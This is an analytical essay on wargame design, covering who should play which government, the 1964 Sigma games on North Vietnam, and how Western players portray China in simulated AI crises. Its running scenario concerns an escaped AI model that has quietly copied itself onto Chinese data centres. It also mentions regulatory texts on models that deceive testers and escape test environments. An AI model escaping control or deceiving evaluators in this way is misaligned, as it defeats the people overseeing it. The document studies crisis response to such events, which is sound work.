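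Checking language models against history is harder than checking students. Snow Globe can draw on a database of 496 past international crises, which could supply cases for the kind of test that Green gave his students, but a model's training data probably included how the well-known ones ended. Green could disguise a dispute by changing the names, but a model may recognise the events anyway. Recent events such as the Medicare breach are safer, provided that the model's training ended before they became public.

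### Which players for which question

An organiser who wants to know what the US government would do first should ask officials, and ask about that decision before anything else. She should count the answers from different kinds of officials separately. The officers in the experiment leaned towards action, so a committee of military people may recommend force more often than the real Principals Committee would. If she lists "wait" as an option and asks why players rejected it, as Downes-Martin advised, she can tell whether they did so by considered judgement or out of habit.

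If an organiser cannot get officials, ordinary adults with similar backgrounds may be better than undergraduates. Kertzer also analysed surveys from 1975 to 2018 in which 5,741 foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the American public answered the same questions. The correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap in opinion therefore came from demographic differences, some of which an organiser can recruit for. These were survey answers, though, and people of the same age and education as officials may still not know how the interagency process works.

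Students are most useful when a designer has several versions of a game and wants to know which difference between them matters, because enough students are available to make the comparison. Language models can help at an earlier stage. A few hundred automated runs may show that a sentence in the brief is ambiguous, or that one option is so attractive that nobody will choose another, and she can fix the game before any human plays it. The human games are still worth running, since players may find a different flaw.

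Technical experts belong in the game when the choice depends on whether a technical claim is true, such as the claim that an AI system can tell friend from foe. The comparisons of officers, elites and students did not test this kind of knowledge. An expert can advise a team of officials without voting, so that the people whose choices the organiser wants to study still make the decision.

Officials are a doubtful choice for the role of the public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) found that foreign policy elites underestimate how strongly the public responds when an international organisation endorses a policy. Elites who thought of the public as isolationist underestimated its approval the most. A few dozen members of the public answering for themselves would fill the role better than an official trying to predict what voters want.

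Kertzer and colleagues found that the elites misjudged the public more by relying on stereotypes than by mirror-imaging, which is projecting their own views onto others. An organiser who warns her players not to assume that others think as they do therefore addresses only one of the two errors, because players who accept that the other side is different can still be wrong about how.

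## The 1964 Sigma games: American officials playing North Vietnam

An organiser can check how well players portrayed a foreign government if that government later faced the same problem, as North Vietnam did. In April and September 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, ran two crisis games, Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64. Americans played the North Vietnamese government and decided how it would respond to American bombing. The real bombing campaign began early in 1965.

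In RAND's political games of the 1950s, which Goldhamer and Speier described, specialists played the countries they studied, so a student of Soviet politics made the Soviet government's decisions. Such a player knows what Soviet leaders have said and done, and will notice a move they would never make. But one specialist's theory then determines how the Soviet government acts for the whole game, and the other players may not know enough to challenge it. For the Sigma games, the Joint Chiefs relied more on people who made or carried out American policy.

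### Who sat in Hanoi's seats

The first game ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with two moves and three teams of about 15 players, according to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. In *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion of the games, Jacob Ganz explained that Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and Yellow played China. A control team of experts judged each move and wrote the next part of the scenario. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* (1964), Bundy, who was President Johnson's national security adviser, named his staff member Michael Forrestal to the Chinese team.

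Harold Ford, a CIA officer who played in April, later wrote the CIA history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. He writes that most of the April players ranked from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, or the civilian equivalent, and that every team had intelligence officers. Most of the September players were far more senior. They included Bundy, Joint Chiefs chairman Earle Wheeler, air force chief Curtis LeMay and deputy defense secretary Cyrus Vance. The September game had no Chinese team.

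Accounts differ on which of these people played Hanoi. The blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes H.R. McMaster, a general and historian, as writing that "Southeast Asia experts" did. Schneider, who moderated the Hoover panel, named William Sullivan, who led an interagency group on Vietnam; Harry Rowen; and John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, who she thought had played Red in both games. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) names Wheeler as the leader of the North Vietnamese team, but it has probably merged the two games. It dates its game to late summer but calls Wheeler the army's chief of staff, a post he had left by then, and its description of the outcome closely matches Ford's description of the April game.

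Sullivan and McNaughton worked on Vietnam constantly, but they were trying to defeat Hanoi, so their knowledge differed from a scholar's. Schneider suggested that some players also drew on a RAND study, which used about 145 interviews with Viet Cong defectors and prisoners and described a highly motivated enemy. The dates make this doubtful. Mai Elliott, who grew up in Hanoi and Saigon and wrote a history of RAND's work in the region, told the same panel that McNaughton heard the results after Congress had passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in August 1964. The April players could not have used those results, but they played Hanoi just as stubbornly.

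### Hanoi's moves in the game and in the war

The games tested an idea that officials associated with Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning. He argued that Hanoi would call off the war in the South for fear of losing its industry and becoming dependent on China. The United States could therefore bomb lightly, pause, and threaten heavier attacks, a strategy officials called graduated pressure.

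In April the Red team responded to the pressure by sending more troops south. McMaster writes that large numbers of regular soldiers entered the Central Highlands of South Vietnam, and that the United States then had to commit its own troops. By the end, according to the CIA history, the Blue team had to choose between greatly expanding the war, which risked a massive Chinese intervention as in Korea, and de-escalating, which would lose it credibility. In a passage from the September game that Schneider read to the Hoover audience, American observers looked for signs that Hanoi was halting its offensive in the two weeks after an air strike, but found none. Viet Cong attacks increased, and the communists in Laos, who had been quiet, started fighting again.

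The table compares these moves with what happened. Its account of the real events relies mainly on Elliott and on Mark Moyar, a historian of the war who also sat on the Hoover panel and whose books use North Vietnamese accounts.

| Question | Hanoi in the games | Hanoi in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Did bombing make it stop? | No | No, through all of 1965 |
| Did it send regular troops south? | Yes, after the bombing began | Yes, starting before the sustained bombing |
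| How did it expect to win? | By outlasting the Americans | By outlasting the Americans, according to Elliott |
| How did it appeal to world opinion? | Ho Chi Minh flew to New York and addressed the United Nations in fluent English | Ho made no such visit |

The second row contains the most important error. Moyar said that North Vietnam sent its first entire division into the South after the American election of November 1964, before the sustained bombing started in February or March 1965. On his account, Hanoi had taken the small American air strikes of August 1964 as a sign of weakness, and it could see the South Vietnamese government failing. In the games, North Vietnam sent troops in response to the bombing. An official who took this literally might conclude that North Vietnam would keep its army out of the South if the United States did not attack it.

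The third row rests partly on the first Sigma game, in 1962. Afterward, the Red team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, quote this remark and find the same pattern throughout the series. In Elliott's very similar account, Ho Chi Minh knew he could not defeat the United States and told his people to fight until the Americans tired and left.

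Ho's trip to New York looks like a plain mistake, whether the Red team or the control team invented it. In the scenario, he wore peasant dress and showed photographs of dead civilians, some of them faked. Moyar objected that officials in 1964 were mainly arguing about how bombing would affect Hanoi and gave much less thought to public relations. But whichever team invented the trip had found a real weakness, since American opinion eventually turned against the war. Players can identify what an adversary will try to exploit and still be wrong about how it will do so.

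Two of the most famous predictions had little to do with North Vietnam's behavior. In Sigma II, the officer playing the US President sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in game time, ten days before Johnson did. Americans were predicting their own government, and the control team ran the calendar, so the close match in dates is mostly luck. McMaster also writes that the game ended after five years of fighting with 500,000 troops committed, a number the real deployment later exceeded. It is hard to see how players fought five years of war in four days and two moves, and Ganz told the Hoover audience that game time usually covered two to four months. The troop figure may be somebody's projection from the last move.

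### The right answer for the wrong reason

Some American policymakers at the time were mirror-imaging, or assuming that Hanoi would reason as they did. McMaster told the Hoover panel that William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, argued in a 1964 memo that Ho would behave like the "reasonable man" of English common law. The Red team, playing Hanoi, accepted losses that Rostow and Bundy thought no sensible government would accept, which is a reason to have someone play the adversary.

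This does not mean that the Red players understood Hanoi. The Los Angeles Times reports that Wheeler made it clear he would not have given in if he had been in the North Vietnamese commanders' place. Whatever role he played in the game, he was an American general asking what he himself would do, which is the reasoning Heuer warned about. His answer happened to match what the Vietnamese did, but it would have been just as firm if Hanoi had been about to give in.

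Players may also generally make adversaries too stubborn. When Blue bombs a steelworks, the Red player doesn't have to live with the damage as a real government would, and he may enjoy frustrating the other team. With North Vietnam, that bias would have made the players' portrayal more accurate, but the same players could have been badly wrong about a government that cared more about its factories.

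Moyar complains that the games mostly tried graduated pressure. LeMay made a similar complaint in 1964, when he said they gave too little weight to air power. If Blue never strikes as hard as it can, nobody learns how Red would respond to such a strike. Moyar thinks players should have tried heavier bombing and an invasion of the North, and he points out that Hanoi agreed to peace in 1972 after the heaviest bombing of the war. But Elliott notes that by then Nixon had started to improve relations with China, which removed much of America's reason for fighting. The games are evidence of how Hanoi would respond to the strategy Johnson chose, but poor evidence of how it would respond to the one LeMay wanted.

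### Saigon had no team

South Vietnam had no team of its own. Blue decided for both it and the United States, although the South Vietnamese government was the weakest part of the American position. Generals had overthrown that government in November 1963 and again in January 1964. By July the new leader, General Khanh, was pressing the United States to "march North", and the American ambassador warned that Khanh's government might seek a negotiated settlement if he failed. A separate team could have had the government demand an invasion, open talks with Hanoi or collapse during Blue's bombing campaign. Without one, these things could happen only if the American players or the control team thought of them.

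Red likewise combined Hanoi with the Viet Cong. Ford and another CIA officer who had played in April in effect objected to this when they wrote to the agency's director, John McCone, that the insurgents drew their strength mostly from the South itself. Even if Hanoi stopped supporting and directing them, they argued, the South would not necessarily win. Moyar puts much more weight on the regular North Vietnamese units, and says that by early 1965 the war was no longer mainly a guerrilla war. With one team playing both Hanoi and the Viet Cong, the insurgents would stop fighting whenever Hanoi told them to. A game could have explored the disagreement by giving the Viet Cong their own player, who could decide whether to keep fighting if Hanoi ordered a ceasefire.

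The two CIA officers also thought the game had underestimated opposition from the American public, Congress and other countries. Nobody played any of these.

### Analysts who wrote instead of playing

A month after Sigma II, American intelligence agencies put the same question to their analysts. In their estimate of 9 October 1964, the agencies judged that gradually increasing air attacks would probably make North Vietnam suspend its military attacks in the South for a while and resume them later. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and expected more attacks. According to the CIA history, events had proved the bureau correct before the end of October.

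Green and Armstrong's experiments suggest that people who did not act out the conflict would fail in this way, but the State Department's analysts were right without acting it out. An interagency group under Robert Johnson, also of the State Department, was right too. Before the April game, it doubted that bombing would work and thought that, at best, Hanoi might reduce its support for the insurgents and appear to end it. Role-play therefore led to a view that several well-informed people already held. It may have helped more by making officials who believed in bombing sit through the consequences than by showing how Hanoi would behave.

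### The players went home and bombed

Sigma II cast the officials who would soon advise President Johnson on whether to bomb North Vietnam. This gave the game an unusually good chance of changing policy, but it had no visible effect on the decision. According to McMaster, McGeorge Bundy found the conclusion "too harsh". Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to the President, although Robert Johnson told the Los Angeles Times that the President had probably read them.

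George Ball, the under secretary of state, took the April game seriously. He asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer. Schneider and Ganz count McCone as another official whom the games made less confident in bombing. The CIA history makes this doubtful for the April game, because in late May McCone was arguing that the United States should hit the North hard and that air attacks might even be conclusive. He "hated all war games" but attended one session of Sigma II because other senior people would be there.

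If Schneider is right, McNaughton played an unyielding enemy in both games. McMaster describes a 1964 memo in which McNaughton argued that the United States could tolerate losing if it fought hard enough to look like a good doctor with an incurable patient. He seems to have accepted that Hanoi might win and still favoured fighting. A player can understand the adversary accurately and use that understanding to justify the policy he already supports.

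Schneider's explanation for the games' lack of influence is that they kept people busy. William Bundy later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for those who might otherwise have pressed Johnson to act before the election. A later game fits this explanation. It began on 26 July 1965, after the meetings at which Johnson had all but decided to send large numbers of troops, and its final session with senior officials was cut from a few hours to 30 minutes.

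### One correct portrayal and several possible Hanois

The two correct portrayals could have been luck, as could the results of Kwa's two AI games. Schneider told the Hoover audience that the players had mostly "hunched in the correct direction", and that a hundred more runs might have ended very differently. The Sigma series reached similar conclusions from 1962 to 1967, but that is limited evidence against luck because one office ran the games, some players returned, and by 1966 everyone could see how the real war was going.

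People still discuss these two games because they came true. Games in which the adversary did something the real one never did tend to be forgotten. To learn how often Americans portray an adversary correctly, a researcher would have to check a full list of such games against later events. The Sigma games show only that American officials, some with regional knowledge, anticipated the main response of a government very unlike their own when the question was simple and the adversary's aims had been consistent for years.

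In the 1980s, RAND researchers led by Paul Davis took a different approach to uncertainty about an adversary. They built an automated war game in which computer models made the decisions for Washington and Moscow. They wrote several Soviet leaders, called Ivans, with different temperaments, including, for example, one who was more willing to take risks and another who was more cautious. An analyst could run the same American plan against each.

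A designer in 1964 could have done this with two versions of Hanoi, one that would give in to save its factories and one that would not. Blue's bombing plan succeeds against the first and leads to a long war against the second. The decision to bomb then depends on how confident Washington is that it faces the first. If success is worth 1 and a long war −4 (both numbers invented), and *q* is the probability that Hanoi gives in, bombing breaks even when *q* = 4(1 − *q*), or *q* = 0.8. McGeorge Bundy could still have called the second version too harsh, but to defend the bombing he would have had to claim that it was less than 20 per cent likely.

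Another advantage of the written rules over a player is that a specialist can read them and object to a particular line. But Americans would have written both versions of Hanoi. If both versions only responded to bombing, neither would have sent a division south before the bombing began.

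## Western players in the Chinese role

The players who produced the careful Chinese government in Intelligence Rising were mostly Western. The Sigma players' version of Hanoi could soon be checked against real events, but Beijing has not yet had to deal in public with an escaped, dangerous AI model. An organiser therefore has to judge a Chinese team mainly by the sources of its players' ideas about China.

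### How a guess becomes a fact about China

Suppose a copy of the escaped American model is running in China, in data centres owned by a Chinese AI developer. The US team asks Beijing to shut them down. The person playing Beijing is an American lawyer who works on AI policy and has never studied China. Her brief states that China wants stability and technological leadership, which is true but doesn't help her decide how to respond.

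Suppose a Western player in the Chinese role does not know who in China can close a data centre or what might stop them. She has to answer within minutes, so she relies on what she knows about Washington, where somebody would ask whether the President has the legal authority and the company would threaten to sue. She replies that Beijing needs evidence strong enough to survive a challenge from the developer.

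The US players have no reason to doubt this. They spend the next turn gathering server logs, the lawyer finds the logs convincing, and the data centres close. In the discussion afterwards, someone says that Beijing will act if Washington shares its evidence. Nobody catches the mistake because everyone has behaved sensibly. A month later, an official reads this claim in a report, with nothing to show that it came from an American lawyer's idea of what governments worry about.

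A facilitator can catch guesswork early by asking the player in the Chinese role after each move whether she relied on a document, experience of China or a guess. The notetaker writes the answer beside the move. This takes a minute and lets readers of the report see how much of China's portrayal was guesswork.

Politicians have publicly drawn lessons from such games. The Hoover Institution's *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* describes a game in which members of a congressional committee advised a US president during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, while staff from a think tank played China. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the committee, said afterwards that the game had revealed a need to "arm Taiwan to the teeth". The game could only show what would deter the think-tank staff, though he may be right, and many people agree with him for reasons unconnected with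 the game.

People can also read too much into what the real Chinese government says. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump wrote that Xi Jinping "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept writing "AI". In a game, note-takers could easily record a similarly polite answer as a Chinese concession, and no real ministry would correct them.

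### Who would close the data centres

The organiser might cast five people in the Chinese role to represent more than one view within the government. Copying the US National Security Council, they play a president, a national security adviser and the ministers for defence, foreign affairs and commerce. The adviser calls a meeting. The foreign minister wants to help Washington, the defence minister suspects a trick and the commerce minister worries about the developer's customers. The president hears them out and orders the data centres closed, and the adviser phones his American counterpart, all in twenty minutes.

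The players are right that Xi's decision is final if the question reaches him. He leads the Communist Party, chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, and heads the Party's commissions for national security and cyberspace. But the players have put the wrong people around him. In China, Party bodies make the major decisions and ministries carry them out, and the defence minister does not command the armed forces. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, has no counterpart on an American council, so a team that copies the council leaves it out.

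Several state bodies would also have a claim to deal with the developer. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) lists the Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the rules on data and cybersecurity, and the ministries and commissions for science, industry and economic planning. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, so its officials serve both the state and the Party. The same paper places a National New Generation AI Governance Committee at the "apex" of AI policy. This committee of ministry representatives, company leaders and academics can shape policy but is unlikely to make an emergency decision at night, so a player who took "apex" literally might wrongly have it issue the shutdown order.

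The question may take a while to reach Xi. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It asks companies to set up response teams, decide in advance when to alert more senior people, and hold drills.

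The guide has four levels of severity. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the level depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs one level down. An escaped model that has quietly copied itself may have caused no business loss or visible harm, so the developer's staff could reasonably give it a low rating. Staff at Services Australia similarly gave the Medicare breach a low rating.

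The developer might also prefer to keep quiet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Chinese AI companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), which quotes him, also says that in October 2026 researchers reported a "fleet" of AI agents linked to Tencent that were trying to get information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways, that nobody had deliberately targeted anything, and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. Someone playing a Chinese developer could use this reply almost word for word.

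Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. But the rules don't give outside evaluators ongoing access inside the company while it develops a model. A Chinese team that automatically knows what its developers know is therefore probably better informed than the real government would be.

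The next table compares the two versions of the decision. Some of the right-hand column is inference because documents written for companies describe the start of an incident much better than they describe the moment when leaders take over.

| Question | Team that copies the US council | What Chinese documents and experts suggest | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices first? | An intelligence agency, which tells the president | The developer's staff, who decide how serious it is | Fairly firm for the procedure, weak for what staff would do |
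| Who deals with the developer? | The commerce minister | The cyberspace regulator, probably with other agencies and the local government | Moderate |
| Who orders the shutdown? | The president, after one meeting | Possibly a regulator for one site, and the top leadership if the case is large or involves Washington | Weak |
| Who answers Washington? | The national security adviser | Unclear, though trade officials have led the recent talks | Moderate for the talks, weak for an emergency |

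Instead of closing a building, officials could also cut the data centres off from the outside and leave the machines running. China's Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council, the country's cabinet, to approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area during a major security incident. An American player who has never heard of this power will probably see only two choices, closing the data centres or leaving them alone.

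### Who picks up the phone

Trade negotiators held the AI talks of September 2026. The last row of the table would therefore surprise many Western players, who might expect generals or security advisers to discuss a dangerous AI model. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York on 20 September, opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, the governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced.

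Announcing a channel leaves much undecided. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked in November how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement would matter if the escaped model reached a weapons system, but it would not help an American official who needs a data centre closed immediately.

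In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would then need to agree when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. China-US Focus published a more sceptical view that a hotline has questionable value because earlier crisis lines between the two countries worked badly.

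A game can include this uncertainty by routing the US team's call to a Chinese official who can take a message but has no authority to act, then giving no reply from Beijing for a whole turn. The American players may take the silence as a sign of guilt, when the developer's engineers are still arguing over the severity rating. Five people playing the Chinese role at one table would not produce this silence, because they can answer immediately.

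### A China that is too united or too hostile

Players who know that China differs from the United States can make the opposite mistake of exaggerating the difference. In November Trump said that China "has no guardrails" for AI, except that "whatever President Xi says goes". AFP, which reported the remark, noted that Beijing has complex rules on the use of AI. A Chinese team based on Trump's description would need only one player, who would never have to wait for a company, a ministry or a province. Players in Intelligence Rising simplified China in this way to some extent when they let the Chinese government and its technology company act as one.

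Chinese officials also have conflicting goals. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises "safe and orderly" development and promotes the AI Plus programme, which aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). An official who has to close a large data centre is choosing between these aims and may have to answer for the one he neglects. Two Chinese players, one responsible for security and the other for growth, could act out this conflict.

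A game's design can make the Chinese side hostile. StrategyPage's *Forces* (2026) describes a Pentagon game about a war in 2034 in which Chinese forces had already occupied some of the larger Philippine islands. Experienced American wargamers commanded those forces, could do whatever the rules allowed, and won. This is a good way to find weaknesses in an American plan, but the players were told to beat the American side regardless of what Chinese commanders would have done.

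CSIS's Taiwan game had a similar aim. Army Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022) reports that its players were retired officers, think-tank experts and officials, and that most sessions reached a stalemate on the island after about three weeks of simulated fighting. In the Schar School's *Crisis Simulation* at George Mason University, a game for graduate students, a separate team played China, and the scenario escalated from a quarantine of Taiwan to an attack. Such games can help people study what happens if China attacks, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would, because the organisers decided beforehand that it would.

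Some organisers have tried to get closer to Beijing's view. In August 2025, 25 academics, analysts and current or former US officials spent two days at Syracuse University planning the capture of Taiwan as if they were the Chinese leadership. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025) concludes that the huge landings in standard American scenarios may not reflect Beijing's thinking, since it has options involving less force and more politics. Stimson Center's *Is a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan the Most Likely Scenario?* (2023) had earlier suggested that all-out war might be Beijing's least preferred option.

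Vermilion China's *Struggling Through the Problem Set* objects that it is normal for a team to play the adversary, and that the team's members try to think like Party leaders in nearly every game. This is a fair objection to the claim of novelty, but it also makes the Syracuse result more awkward for everyone else. If two sets of players both try to think like Party leaders but portray China differently, at least one of them has failed. The difference may come from the task. The Syracuse players had two days to look for a way to win using few resources, while a team that has to answer an American move every half hour will tend to use the forces on the map.

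Rules can also prevent hostility. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a game in which teams competed for influence and military bases in the Indo-Pacific but could not start a fight. The designers wanted players to practise "strategic empathy", or seeing a situation from another government's point of view. The ban on fighting left them time for this, but it also meant that China was peaceful because the rules required it.

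A team that plays China as hostile might use the confusion of an AI crisis to blockade Taiwan. The facilitator should allow the blockade, but should first ask the players what they think Beijing would gain and what it would fear. If they mention only the gain, they are probably playing a villain.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran a simulated AI crisis that included a Chinese role in Washington on 8 April 2025. The players came from a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies, which attracts people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. According to IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), they first heard about the institute's research on AI risks, then played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China.

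The crisis opened with ambiguous intelligence reports that an advanced AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence. The players had to decide under time pressure what to believe and how strongly to respond.

This gives the Chinese player a harder job than anyone else. The Americans can react to the reports in front of them, but somebody has to know whether China interfered and whether it really has such a system. If the brief settles both, the player can concentrate on what to admit; otherwise, the player has to invent China's actions and abilities as well as its intentions. IST's account does not include the brief or identify who played China, so readers cannot tell which happened.

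One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He was presumably thinking of the American government. A Chinese player who assumed the same about Beijing would have been partly wrong, because China had added AI incidents to its national emergency plan two months earlier. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for such incidents at the national level. This does not mean that anyone in China has rehearsed closing a data centre. But a Chinese player could make good use of the plan by asking the Americans the uncomfortable question of what they had prepared.

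### An exercise with Chinese participants

Detailed public reports of AI crisis games in which Chinese players play the Chinese government are rare at best. The closest example comes from Track 2 dialogues, unofficial talks in which former officials and experts discuss subjects their governments find difficult. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official describes a role-play in which an AI-enabled weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot. The organisers called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land. One side had to convince the other that the algorithm had made a mistake and that nobody had intended to attack.

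The participants soon realised that, with relations between Washington and Beijing so tense, each side would assume the attack was deliberate unless the weapon's owner had been open about its safety testing beforehand. The American official called this an "eye-opener" for the Chinese, who in his view had preferred to discuss general principles.

His account is useful for understanding the problem but gives little reliable information about the players. He spoke anonymously, he is the only witness, and he was pleased that the Chinese had come to share the American preference for detail. Chinese participants might remember it differently. He does not say who played which country or what anyone offered. With invented countries, Chinese participants could speak more freely because nobody could mistake their moves for Beijing's policy, but for the same reason their moves reveal little about that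 policy.

The same article shows how easily the two sides misunderstood each other outside a game. They meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapon" and noticed only when they wrote down their definitions. Brookings (2025) reports that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019, wrote a shared glossary to address a similar problem. A Western team playing China in English will never have this problem.

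More exercises may follow. In May 2026, Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre, called for "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In a parallel exercise, each country would play the same crisis at home with its own people and then swap results. Chinese players would not have to perform in front of Americans, but each country would still need somebody to play the other. The results would therefore show how each side imagines its rival, and each could then correct the other's portrayal.

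### What the remedies cost

An organiser who wants a better Chinese team has several options. The costs below are rough judgements except for the figure on dialogues.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Western China specialists | A day or two of a scarce person's time | One specialist's theory becomes China's policy |
| Former diplomats | Similar | They know how Beijing negotiates better than how it decides |
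| Chinese scholars | Travel, translation and years of building trust; one series of nuclear talks cost the US about $5 million over 15 years | They may guard their words, and they are not leaders |
| A brief drawn from Chinese sources | A few weeks' work by someone who reads Chinese | Public documents leave out most of what leaders say in private |
| Several rival briefs | Many more sessions | The organiser gets several answers and may not know which to believe |

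Specialists may not want to play. A China scholar at a US war college told The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* that he had tried to stay out of the college's games. Playing often doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of China, either. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, by someone who regularly plays the adversary in Pentagon games, observes that such players learn more than their opponents because they go through so many versions of a conflict. They learn what works in the game, but how much that teaches them about what works in Beijing depends on how well the designers understood it.

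Former diplomats have the advantage of having seen China turn down proposals firsthand. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave American proposals for AI safety talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. It later agreed, after seeing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. A diplomat who left government before that change might still play China as refusing to talk.

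Chinese scholars can correct mistakes that nobody else in the room would notice. But according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, much of the academic debate about AI in China has little influence on policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, likewise describe a new association of leading Chinese AI experts that faces substantial challenges at home. A professor in Beijing asked to play the Politburo, like one at Harvard asked to play the White House, will know more than a foreigner but may still be wrong about their own leaders.

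A Chinese player also has to think about who is listening. The former official in the Track 2 talks was sure that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. A Chinese scholar who plays a frightened or divided leadership could have trouble explaining it when he gets home, so his safest course is to repeat official policy. Private sessions and invented countries reduce the pressure. Chinese participation can also decline. CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that the Pentagon stopped funding the nuclear talks in 2019 because fewer Chinese participants were coming and Beijing would not agree to official talks.

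A written brief costs less, and other people can check it. It could start with Chinese documents on AI and add records of how Chinese participants argued in past talks. Pacific Forum (2024) compares how the two sides approached the same nuclear topics over several years, which is more revealing than a single speech. Swaine (2024) draws on many years of unofficial talks about crises and notes that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 helped lay the groundwork for China's military build-up. Few American players will remember that crisis, so the brief can explain that Chinese officials do.

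The brief also needs a date. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered it significant that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledged that criminals could misuse open models. The third version, from 2026, mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their testers and escape from test environments. A player in the Chinese role with a brief from 2024 might be baffled by an escaped model, even though Chinese regulators have already described that risk.

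### Three briefs for the same request

Rival briefs are most useful where informed people disagree. According to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Chan argues that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat to humanity and worry more that it could help a mass movement topple the Party. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire predicted before a Trump–Xi summit that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and called for maximum pressure through export controls. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, gathers Chinese statements that point to cooperation.

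An organiser could write a brief for each view and give each version of the Chinese team the same request to close the data centres. In the version that puts Party control first, the team acts at once if the model is spreading political messages, and may wait if it is only copying itself. In the suspicious version, the team takes the request as an American attempt to shut down a competitor. It also wants its engineers to study the advanced American model on Chinese servers before anyone deletes it. In the cooperative version, the team cuts the connection and asks for technical help on equal terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has written that China would not accept "being folded passively" into safety rules that the United States defines alone.

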